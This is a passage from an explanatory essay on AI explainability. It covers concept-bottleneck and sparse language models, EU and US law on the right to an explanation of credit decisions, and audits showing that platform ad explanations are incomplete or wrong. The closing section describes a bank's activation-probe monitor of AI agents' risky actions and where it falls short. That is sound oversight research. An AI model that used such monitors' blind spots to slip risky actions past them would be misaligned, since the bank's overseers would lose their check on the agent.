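They may still need one, because of *concept leakage*. Suppose the lender used a concept called "stable finances", scored from 0 to 1. Training rewards the model for good final predictions, so it might learn to give otherwise identical applicants 0.74 if they live in an unflagged postcode and 0.70 if they live in a flagged one. The postcode would then affect the decision through a score labelled "stable finances". Changing the score to test the model would not expose the problem, because the decision would change just as the model's makers predict. One remedy is to train the two stages separately, so that the final prediction cannot influence the concept scores.

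### What an input stands in for

A model with no leakage and only three rules can still mislead. The rules for predicting reoffending do not mention race, but age and criminal history were correlated with race in every dataset Rudin had used. Nobody can tell from reading the rules how often they are wrong about black defendants compared with white ones. Someone has to run them on real records and count the errors.

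Reading a model is more useful when an input is plainly irrelevant. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and described the machine rather than the patient. Anyone reading a model that listed "portable" among its reasons would have noticed the problem. Problems with postcodes and past arrests are harder to notice, because these look like reasonable things for a lender or a court to consider.

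### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to build a concept bottleneck into a general language model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented its invitation-only chatbot platform, Clarity, in June as "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". When a user clicks on part of an answer, Clarity shows the concepts behind it and similar passages from the training data. The user can also turn a concept up or down and compare the results. In one demonstration, Plant and Guo asked about the fauna of Africa, turned up "Marine Sea Life", and got an answer about fish.

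The model behind Clarity is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs built it. They first had language models label millions of passages with topics and styles, and condensed the labels into 33,732 concepts. They then trained Steerling to recognise the concepts while it learned to predict text. Just before it chooses a word, it splits its last activation, h, into three parts:

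h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. u is the same sum for about 101,000 concepts that Steerling learned without names, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each word's score splits the same way, and Clarity can calculate how much "Wildlife" contributed to the word "lion".

The split is exact because Guide Labs defines ε as whatever is left of h after subtracting the other two parts. The three parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless, so exactness alone proves little. Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem and trained the model to keep ε small. By their measure, concepts account for 89 per cent of the output in the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind Clarity uses. But that share includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that 89 per cent of the output has a readable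 explanation.

The names are also only roughly right. A language model compared the names of a sample of concepts with the words each concept makes most likely, and the average score was 3.81 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues also ran a study in which people rated the machine-written names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5), but it tested whether the names fitted words typical of the labelled passages, not whether they matched Steerling's internal concepts. Training the model to follow instructions also increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, from 1.55 to 2.86 on a measure where lower is better. The more they overlap, the less a named concept's score reflects how much that topic mattered.

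Everything before the final split is as opaque as in any other language model. The concept machinery makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's weights, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim people can understand the whole model. They call a model inherently interpretable if it reliably provides answers to certain questions about its outputs, whereas Merry and colleagues' test requires an account of every part. Steerling has not passed that test. If it added 36 and 59, the panel might list "arithmetic" without showing whether the model had carried the 1.

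The training passages resemble the answer, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the model learned the answer from them.

When Clarity launched, it could not yet score the words of the prompt. Such scores usually compare a word with a blank that the model has never seen, so the model's reaction to the blank may be meaningless. Steerling learned by filling in masked words, so it has already seen masks used to mark unknown words. Using a mask as the blank therefore removes this objection, but Guide Labs calculates the scores with integrated gradients, which did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests.

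### Turning concepts up and down

If a concept does what its name suggests, turning it up should put that topic into the text. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts and had a language model give each result up to 2 points for including the topic and up to 2 for quality.

| | Topic present | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
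| Early version, concept turned up | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Later version, concept turned up | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the early version, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers then trained the model to respond to this kind of change. The concepts now have a stronger effect than a prompt had on the early version, but the text is worse, so the combined score is about the same.

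In a more worrying example, Plant and Guo turned down the concept "Person-Role Nouns" after Clarity described a typical computer scientist as a man, and the description became gender-neutral. They conclude that people can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But the change only shows that the chatbot stopped using certain words. It might still rank men's applications higher, which can be tested by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

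An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), included Steerling in its experiments and replaced the model's concept values with chosen ones. Its conclusions about using a model's internal workings to correct its errors are pessimistic. However, it describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, when only 8 per cent are, so it is weak evidence about Steerling in particular.

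### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts, across a thousandfold range of computing. They found that concepts reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling averages 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, against 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six open models of similar size, all of which used at least twice as much computing. After instruction training it falls further behind, with 33.6 per cent on a different set of tests, compared with 51.7 to 55.4 per cent for the three strongest of five rivals. The rivals date from 2023 to early 2025 and differ from Steerling in their data and design, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the concepts.

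In a smaller but more telling experiment, the researchers dropped ε, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. The model lost enough ability that Guide Labs decided to keep ε, accepting an unexplained remainder to preserve some of that ability. There seems to be a trade-off between interpretability and ability in language models after all, at least with this design.

### Models with most of their connections removed

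Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to make the computation itself readable. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, they trained small language models with nearly all of the weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which gives the kind of natural boundaries that Merry and colleagues find missing in ordinary networks. The researchers did not choose the concepts in advance. For a given task, they removed every part the model could do without and studied the circuit that remained.

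One task was to end a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, an early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. The model could still do such tasks when the researchers switched off everything outside the circuit, but not when they switched off the circuit itself. On the tasks they tested, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

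This makes more of the mechanism readable than Steerling does, but only for a few simple tasks that the researchers picked by hand. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

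## What do laws require an explanation to show?

Credit agencies usually keep their scoring models secret, even those an outsider could understand, so what an applicant learns about a refusal depends largely on what the law makes companies disclose. Several legal systems give people a right to an explanation and generally require it to be understandable and, at least formally, true. The laws are much less clear about who checks that it is true. The EU's highest court was asked about this directly in 2025 and answered only part of the question.

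### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances too weak. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the authority ordered the agency to give CK this information.

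The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not work out from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined. The city considered the agency's obligation met, although the agency had disclosed nothing new since the ruling.

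CK took the matter to Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed that the agency's information did not match the refusal. The score CK had received suggested very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay even 10 euros a month. The court saw "clear indications" that the information was false and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to disclose. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

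The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. But sending her a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand *how* a company used their data. But press releases aren't binding, and the matching paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data were used.

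The CJEU's ruling ended a long academic dispute over whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in 2017 Goodman and Flaxman argued that it did, while Wachter and colleagues argued that it did not. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The court still found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, because people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

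### The counterfactual hint

The CJEU also said the Vienna court could find that the agency would comply by telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which CDBF, a Swiss banking-law site, considers a good method.

Such an explanation can be true and still hide the effect of the flagged postcode, as in the lender's refusal letter. "An income 5,000 higher would have been enough" should not satisfy the judgment by itself, because the applicant must also be able to tell which data the lender used. If the letter also listed the postcode, the applicant would know to ask about it, but would learn how much it mattered only if the lender chose to give a counterfactual for the postcode too.

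Choosing which counterfactuals to give gets harder as models use more variables. According to *SAFE White Paper 116*, credit scoring may increasingly rely on hundreds of interacting variables. A company could not concisely list a counterfactual for every combination, so it would have to select a few, and it could select the least embarrassing ones.

A company with a simple model could instead disclose its formula with a sentence of explanation. This might well comply, since the CJEU objected to "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and the lender's formula has three weights that most applicants could follow. It would also show the applicant the whole model.

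### Could CK check the explanation?

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data behind each factor in the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this.

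An applicant may need other people's scores to detect a false explanation. Under the lender's formula, the applicant who earns 40,000 and lives in a flagged postcode scores 8 − 4 = 4. Suppose the lender claimed that it ignores postcodes and gives 1 point per 10,000 of income. This false formula also yields 4, so the applicant could not refute it from their own score. But it also gives 4 to someone with the same income and no missed payments in an unflagged postcode, whose real score is 8. Seeing that person's real score would let the applicant refute the lender's claim.

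The Vienna court therefore asked whether information is "meaningful" only if it lets CK check whether the decision was based on what the agency told her. The court warned that otherwise any company could provide incorrect information and the right would be useless.

The CJEU merged this question with two others and did not answer it with a yes or no. It pointed out that CK could check her personal data under another part of Article 15. If the agency had withheld the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could demand that too. If the "actual" profiling gave a different result from the equal weighting the agency had described, the agency would have to explain the difference.

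These remedies could expose the contradiction in CK's case, because she would see both results. They would help less against a company that gives a false but consistent explanation. The explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", so it has to be true. However, the CJEU did not say that the person who receives it is entitled to the expert's list or any other means of testing it.

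### Trade secrets and the authorities

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company which believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't decide this in advance, so an Austrian law that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

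The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court must independently verify that the company's information is accurate. In its answer, the CJEU mentioned only the weighing of interests. An authority that holds the formula and CK's data could easily check whether they produce her score, and the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs for its work. The authority decides whether to make this check. A consumer-law blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), calls the mandatory disclosure to authorities "a first step", since credit agencies had long refused to reveal how they weigh people's data.

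Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for financial service providers that it would apply a high standard from then on. It said that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the information must deal with the individual's own case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to provide the information or to cooperate with the authority. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an 825 million euro fine for Uber with the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

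### Who made the decision?

Article 15's duty to explain covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". For years, credit agencies could avoid this duty by saying that they had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The bank, however, did not know how the agency had calculated the number.

The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the ruling as holding that producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The agency, which knows the method, therefore has to explain the score. SCHUFA later welcomed the judgment in CK's case and, according to heise's *ECJ*, felt vindicated in its efforts to be more transparent.

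In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, also thought that an explanation should describe both the model in general and the individual result. National courts had often asked for less. According to Górski, a Dutch appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases.

A general explanation would be enough for the lender's formula, because applicants could combine the weights with their own data. It fails when inputs interact. In the two-drug example, drug B lowers the predicted risk on average but raises it for a patient who also takes drug A, so a general explanation would be true of the model but wrong about that patient. The Datenschutzbehörde's demand for an answer about the individual case therefore improves on the older rulings.

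### What the newer EU rules add

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Article 18(8) lets consumers ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their own view, ask for a person to get involved, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

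The directive covers more decisions than the GDPR because, as Górski points out, automated processing only has to be "involved". A loan officer who reads a score and then decides personally still owes the applicant an explanation. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who learned about the flagged postcode could ask whether the lender was allowed to use it. But the directive's wording on explanations concerns clarity, and the lender that wrote the explanation also conducts the review that might reveal it to be false.

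Article 13 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output, in instructions that are both correct and clear. Article 86 requires those organisations to give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

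Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant whom a program ranked low. The employer could write that the program ranked all the candidates, that a recruiter read the top 20 applications, and that the applicant's was not among them. This would accurately describe the program's role but not explain why it ranked the applicant low. An employer that bought the program may not know why, and what it can find out depends on the developer's instructions. Market surveillance authorities can find out more because the Act gives them access to source code.

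Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, so the Consumer Credit Directive applies there instead. Article 86 matters more for uses such as recruitment.

The Act's main duties, which apply to high-risk systems, have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from these duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

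### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant scored too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant can't tell whether it was too short or too long.

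US law is therefore more explicit than the EU directive about accuracy but less demanding about understanding. Even when all the reasons are accurate, which ones the applicant receives depends on how the lender selects them. The commentary accepts two methods for scoring systems, and others with similar results. A lender can select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or the average of all applicants. The two methods give the following results for the applicant in the flagged postcode, using invented averages.

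| | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | +8 | 0 | −4 |
| Average of those who just passed | +7 | −1 | −1 |
| Average of all applicants | +12 | −2 | −1 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short only on postcode, by 3 points. Compared with everyone, the biggest shortfall is 4 points on income, and postcode comes second. A letter based on either comparison would be accurate and lawful, but if the lender listed only the top reason, its choice of comparison would determine whether the letter named postcode or income. SHAP and LIME disagree for much the same reason.

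In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that use them must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. None of the other rules described here comes as close to requiring a test of faithfulness. The circular is only guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law, but the duty to give specific reasons is in Regulation B itself. Applicants can sue under the Act, and regulators can examine the lender's model, but the letter alone does not let an applicant check the reasons.

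### Bank supervisors and an Asian law

Bank supervisors, by contrast, care about explanations because a bank can lose a great deal of money through a model it doesn't understand. Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers the models, including AI, that federally regulated banks and insurers use. The office expects these institutions to examine riskier models more closely and to have models reviewed by people who did not develop them.

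This guideline gives nothing to a customer whom the bank has refused. But the reviewers have the model, the data and the training to run tests that an applicant can't, so they are more likely than a complaint to uncover a false explanation. This depends on whether they test the explanations customers receive or only the model's predictions. Górski cites interviews in which banks said they preferred simple models their staff could follow, and used explanations mainly to improve those models.

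South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. As far as is technically feasible, companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems for screening loan applications, must be prepared to explain the results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data. The feasibility limit could excuse companies from explaining their most opaque models, which applicants know least about, whereas the CJEU refused to accept complexity as an excuse. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds no right to an explanation in India.

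| Rule | Who explains to whom | Must it be understandable? | Must it be accurate? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Company that makes the decision or score, to the person concerned | Yes | Yes | Authority or court, and the person in part |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to applicant | Yes | Not expressly | Lender, in a review the applicant requests |
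| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to the organisation using the system | Yes | Yes, for the instructions | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | Yes | Not expressly | Market surveillance authority |
| US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Specific, but need not say how a factor counted | Yes | Regulator or court |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Bank's developers to its reviewers and supervisor | Yes, for experts | Yes, for the model | Reviewers and supervisor |
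| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Provider to the person affected | Yes | Not expressly | Science ministry |

### A "regulatory fiction"?

Górski argues that many of these requirements achieve little, because companies can meet them with technical explanations that don't help consumers understand decisions. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction" and argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP serve developers who want to improve a model. An applicant who reads that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection still doesn't know what to do about it. General weights can confuse people further, because income may carry half the weight overall while credit history decided the applicant's case. Even the source code and training data would not help most people, because they couldn't use them.

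The evidence for this comes mainly from lawyers. In one study that Górski cites, participants saw legal texts in which a program had marked the passages that most influenced its classification, and were unsure what to make of the markings. In another, tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. These results are a good argument against sending customers raw output from SHAP. They are less relevant to a plain counterfactual, which is also a technical explanation but does suggest what to do. Górski's example is advice to an applicant to cancel some credit cards.

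Other researchers have had trouble matching methods to laws. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements for explanation methods from data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the fiduciary duties of people who manage others' affairs. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed technical explanations of credit decisions, and the researchers could not name one method that complied with the GDPR. The scholars judged the explanations largely by whether they would help people exercise their rights. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research in this area fails to connect the law with the methods it is supposed to assess.

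### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Górski proposes asking the company to justify its decision instead of explaining how the model works. People expect a judge's ruling to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from one to the other, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who consults an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and a bank that buys a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons. The bank would say what data it used, why those data are relevant and how they led to the decision, while the model could remain a black box.

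A justification would give applicants something to dispute, but it need not mention what made the difference to the decision. Suppose the lender writes that an income of 40,000 is too low for the loan under its lending policy. The letter is clear, and an applicant could dispute it, for instance by offering evidence of a pay rise, but they would never learn that the same income would have been more than enough in an unflagged postcode.

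A judge's reasons are useful even if they leave out the judge's private motives, because a higher court can examine whether the reasons support the ruling. A lender's reasons for refusing an applicant would need a comparable check. One option is to run the model on other applicants who match the refused one in every respect the lender cited. If the model approves some of them, the stated reasons are incomplete. So the lender can write its justification in ordinary language, but someone still has to test it on the model.

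Two cases that Górski mentions show why it matters whether the stated reasons actually determined a decision. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), US courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score because the sentence had a separate rationale. That rationale protects the defendant only if it would have led to the same sentence without the score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and could give no reason beyond the computer's output. Requiring reasons would have helped those families, provided officials had not simply written them afterwards to fit the score.

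Górski thinks language models could write the justifications, using the details of the case and the output of explanation tools. Since these models invent things, Górski would add a layer of logical rules that encode what experts know about the scoring system. The rules might catch some errors, but those that remain could do harm, because a good explanation may discourage people from objecting even when the decision is wrong. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which explaining how the AI reached its decisions raised trust in court rulings and made people less inclined to appeal against unfavourable ones.

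### What would show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things a refused applicant might want: *recourse*, where the applicant accepts the decision and asks what to change to get a different one, and *contestation*, where the applicant holds that the decision was a mistake. Counterfactuals serve recourse well, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that they and other common explanation methods are weak grounds for contesting a decision.

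They start from how a lender decides. It approves an applicant if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data that the lender has recorded, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that someone with those data will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. By its own standards, it ought to approve the applicant if p(x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true data and p the true probability for people with those data. Contesting the decision on these grounds means showing that the two comparisons come out differently.

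Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. But the model may still be right about this applicant and wrong about someone who asks for slightly more. The explanation has revealed a flaw in the model without giving the lender a reason to reverse its decision. (Günther and colleagues' theorem points the same way, since it implies that such explanations often rule out very little about a complex model.)

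Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should change the lender's mind:

- *Incorrect data.* Someone who earns 35,000 in an unflagged postcode scores 7 − 3 = 4 if the lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment. Correcting the record raises the score to 7, and the lender should approve the loan.
- *Predictive multiplicity.* Other models with equally good support from the data and from theory disagree about this applicant, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model.
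- *Overruling evidence.* The lender ignored a fact outside its model that would have changed the outcome, such as a guarantee from a wealthy relative.

They argue that people in the EU already have a legal right to some of this evidence. The right to the first kind is clearest because the CJEU confirmed in CK's case that Article 15 lets people check whether a company's data about them are correct. An applicant can do that with a copy of the record, without understanding the model. The third kind mostly requires knowing which facts the model leaves out. The second is much harder to get because someone has to train the alternative models, and normally only the lender has the data.

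Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the lender's own standards and deliberately set aside whether those standards are fair. The applicant in the flagged postcode may have a complaint about fairness: that the lender should not count a postcode against anyone. The applicant's data are correct, every competing model might reach the same decision, and the lender may have overlooked nothing. But the applicant can't raise this complaint until they know that the lender counted their postcode against them.

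## What do companies mean by explainable AI, and who checks their claims?

A lender that has to explain its refusals may buy software to write the explanations, and then depends on what the vendor means by "explainable". Vendors use the word for importance scores, standard reasons, links to sources, activity logs and displayed reasoning, which support quite different claims about a model. Researchers have audited some of the explanations most people see, those attached to adverts and recommended videos, and found omissions and plain errors. They could detect these mainly because they had arranged to know the right answer in advance, which customers cannot do.

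### Five products under one label

Suppose the lender hands its applications to an AI agent, a language model that can look up records and run other software. The agent refuses the applicant in the flagged postcode. The table shows the explanation each kind of product might give the applicant. It uses the invented averages from the American example.

| Product | What it might show | What that supports |
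|---|---|---|
| Importance scores (Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes SHAP values) | Income −4, missed payments +2, postcode −3 | The score is 5 points below the average applicant's, and SHAP divides the gap this way |
| Reason codes (FICO supplies them with its credit scores) | Postcode | The applicant lost more points here than people who only just passed |
| Source citations (the search engine Perplexity links its answers to web pages) | A link to the lender's policy, which sets the pass mark at 5 | The policy may contain support for the refusal |
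| Activity log (Microsoft Purview records the use of its Copilot assistant) | The agent opened the file, ran the scoring program and sent the letter | These steps took place, in this order |
| Displayed reasoning (ChatGPT shows a summary) | The income is modest for this loan | The model wrote something like this before it answered |

All five could be accurate. Yet the importance scores put income ahead of the postcode, the reason code names only the postcode, and the other three products don't mention it. A citation shows where support may lie, and a log shows what the agent did, but neither shows why. A log is still the right evidence for some disputes. If the agent sent the letter before it ran the scoring program, for example, the log would prove it. (Guide Labs' concept panels are a sixth product, with a different gap between the label and the mechanism.)

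### Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?"

Since 2014, Facebook has let people ask why they are seeing an advert. A typical answer was that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. Most answers then added that there "may be other reasons", such as the user's age and location.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested whether Facebook's explanations to users were complete and correct. They divided the process of showing an advert into three stages: Facebook infers users' attributes from their activity, advertisers choose which attributes to target, and Facebook's software runs an auction to decide which eligible person sees which advert. Facebook explained only the first two stages.

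The researchers wrote a browser extension that collected 26,173 adverts and their explanations from 35 volunteers. They could not tell from this collection whether the explanations were true, because only the advertisers knew whom they had targeted. So the researchers ran 135 campaigns of their own, promoting holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice to groups that included their volunteers, and compared their targeting instructions with the explanations the volunteers received. In 96 of the campaigns, at least one volunteer saw the advert.

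In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes at once. Every explanation named exactly one attribute, and when the attributes were of the same type, it was always the most common one. One advert targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), and its explanation mentioned video games. The rarer attribute better explains why someone got the advert, so Facebook's rule seems to pick the less informative reason.

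The rule also lets advertisers hide how they target people. An advertiser who wants to reach expatriates from one country could add the attribute "all mobile devices", which 2 billion people share. If the pattern holds, the explanation would then mention only the mobile device attribute.

Other omissions were just as systematic:

- When advertisers used data from a broker such as Acxiom, the explanation named the broker but not the attribute, which could be something like a person's net worth.
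- When advertisers uploaded a list of customers' contact details, users did not learn whether the advertiser had their email address or their phone number.
- Explanations never mentioned exclusions, although advertisers can ask Facebook to leave out people with a certain attribute.

Facebook's explanations also included targeting criteria that the advertiser hadn't chosen. In 65 campaigns, the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation suggested that they may want to reach people living in or near the volunteer's location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading instead of incorrect because of the word "may".

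The volunteers were mostly the researchers' colleagues and relatives, and the evidence for the rule about common attributes comes from 23 campaigns. Still, one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of completeness, and the audit found dozens. The audit's main limit is that it could not examine the auction. Even a full list of the advertiser's choices would not show why Facebook's software picked a particular person from the millions who were eligible.

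### When the software chooses the audience

That gap matters more now because Meta, Facebook's owner, has since introduced AI tools that find an audience, so advertisers no longer need to describe one. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 adverts from 201 Facebook users. For 67 per cent of the local adverts, such as those for a clinic or an event in one town, the explanation gave only generic facts, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

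Castleman and Korolova call such explanations unfaithful to the adverts, but they may accurately report what the advertisers asked for. If a clinic left the choice of audience to Meta's software, it may have specified only adults in the United States. The explanation would then describe the clinic's decision rather than the model's, which was the one that mattered. This is the likely reason for the mismatch, but it is unconfirmed because the researchers could not tell which adverts had used the AI tools.

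They also tested a Facebook button meant to reduce adverts on a topic. People who used it did not see significantly fewer adverts about parenting or weight control than a control group did. However, only 74 people used the button, too few to show that it does nothing, and for both topics the difference was in the direction Facebook promises.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main reasons they see an advert. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 48,511 explanations that users in Germany received. On Instagram and Facebook, about 99 per cent of the explanations in the sample were precise, meaning they gave an actual age range, place or interest. On YouTube, about 99 per cent were vague, with phrases such as "Google's estimation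 of your interests".

Unlike precision, accuracy is hard to measure from an explanation's text alone, so Benzaamia and colleagues ran experiments. They set up four new YouTube profiles with different privacy settings and ran the same 60 searches on each. Eleven adverts appeared on all four profiles. The explanations listed search terms as a reason only on the profile with personalisation and search history switched on. On the other three, they listed only the time of day and general location. The sample is small, and one campaign can reach people by more than one route, but the pattern suggests that the explanations depended more on the privacy settings than on why the adverts were shown.

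In their second, cleaner experiment, they placed a YouTube advert themselves and specified only that the viewers should be in France. Google's public archive of adverts then listed demographic information and contextual signals as further choices by the advertiser. The entry was wrong whether Google's software had added these or nobody had used them.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked TikTok's explanations using automated accounts, so they had a complete record of what each account had done. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. A person who didn't clearly remember their own comments might well have believed this.

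These experiments all rely on a planted answer, such as a goal that researchers trained into a language model. Without one, outsiders can check very little. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classified 210 explanations, labels and controls on six social media platforms and found that these features often made the platforms easier to understand but seldom let users verify or contest anything, especially about recommendations.

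### A bank that reads its model's activations

Some companies want explanations for their own use. A bank wants a warning before its AI agent places a trade or emails a client, and it has no reason to accept that warning just because it sounds convincing.

Two analysts at Barclays have built such a monitor. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, read an agent's activations just before each step and estimate whether the step requires a tool, such as a search or a calculation, and how much harm the next action could do. They average the activations over the last 32 tokens and use sparse autoencoders to convert them into a long list of features, z. A probe then calculates

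p(tool needed) = σ(w · z + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A second probe sorts actions into low risk (looking something up), medium (writing a file) and high (sending an email or deleting an account).

They tested the probes on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, using records of agents' work that they had kept out of training.

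| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| "Is a tool needed?" | 75.3% right | 71.4% right |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| "How risky is the action?" | 90.3% right | 88.5% right |
| Always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The paper's error tables let readers calculate baselines for comparison. The risk probe has the higher accuracy, but it barely beats a rule that calls every action safe, because nearly nine in ten actions were low risk. It is useful because it catches about 70 per cent of the dangerous ones. It also did badly on unfamiliar material. In a trading exercise from another benchmark, it rated all five steps high risk, including two that only looked up information.

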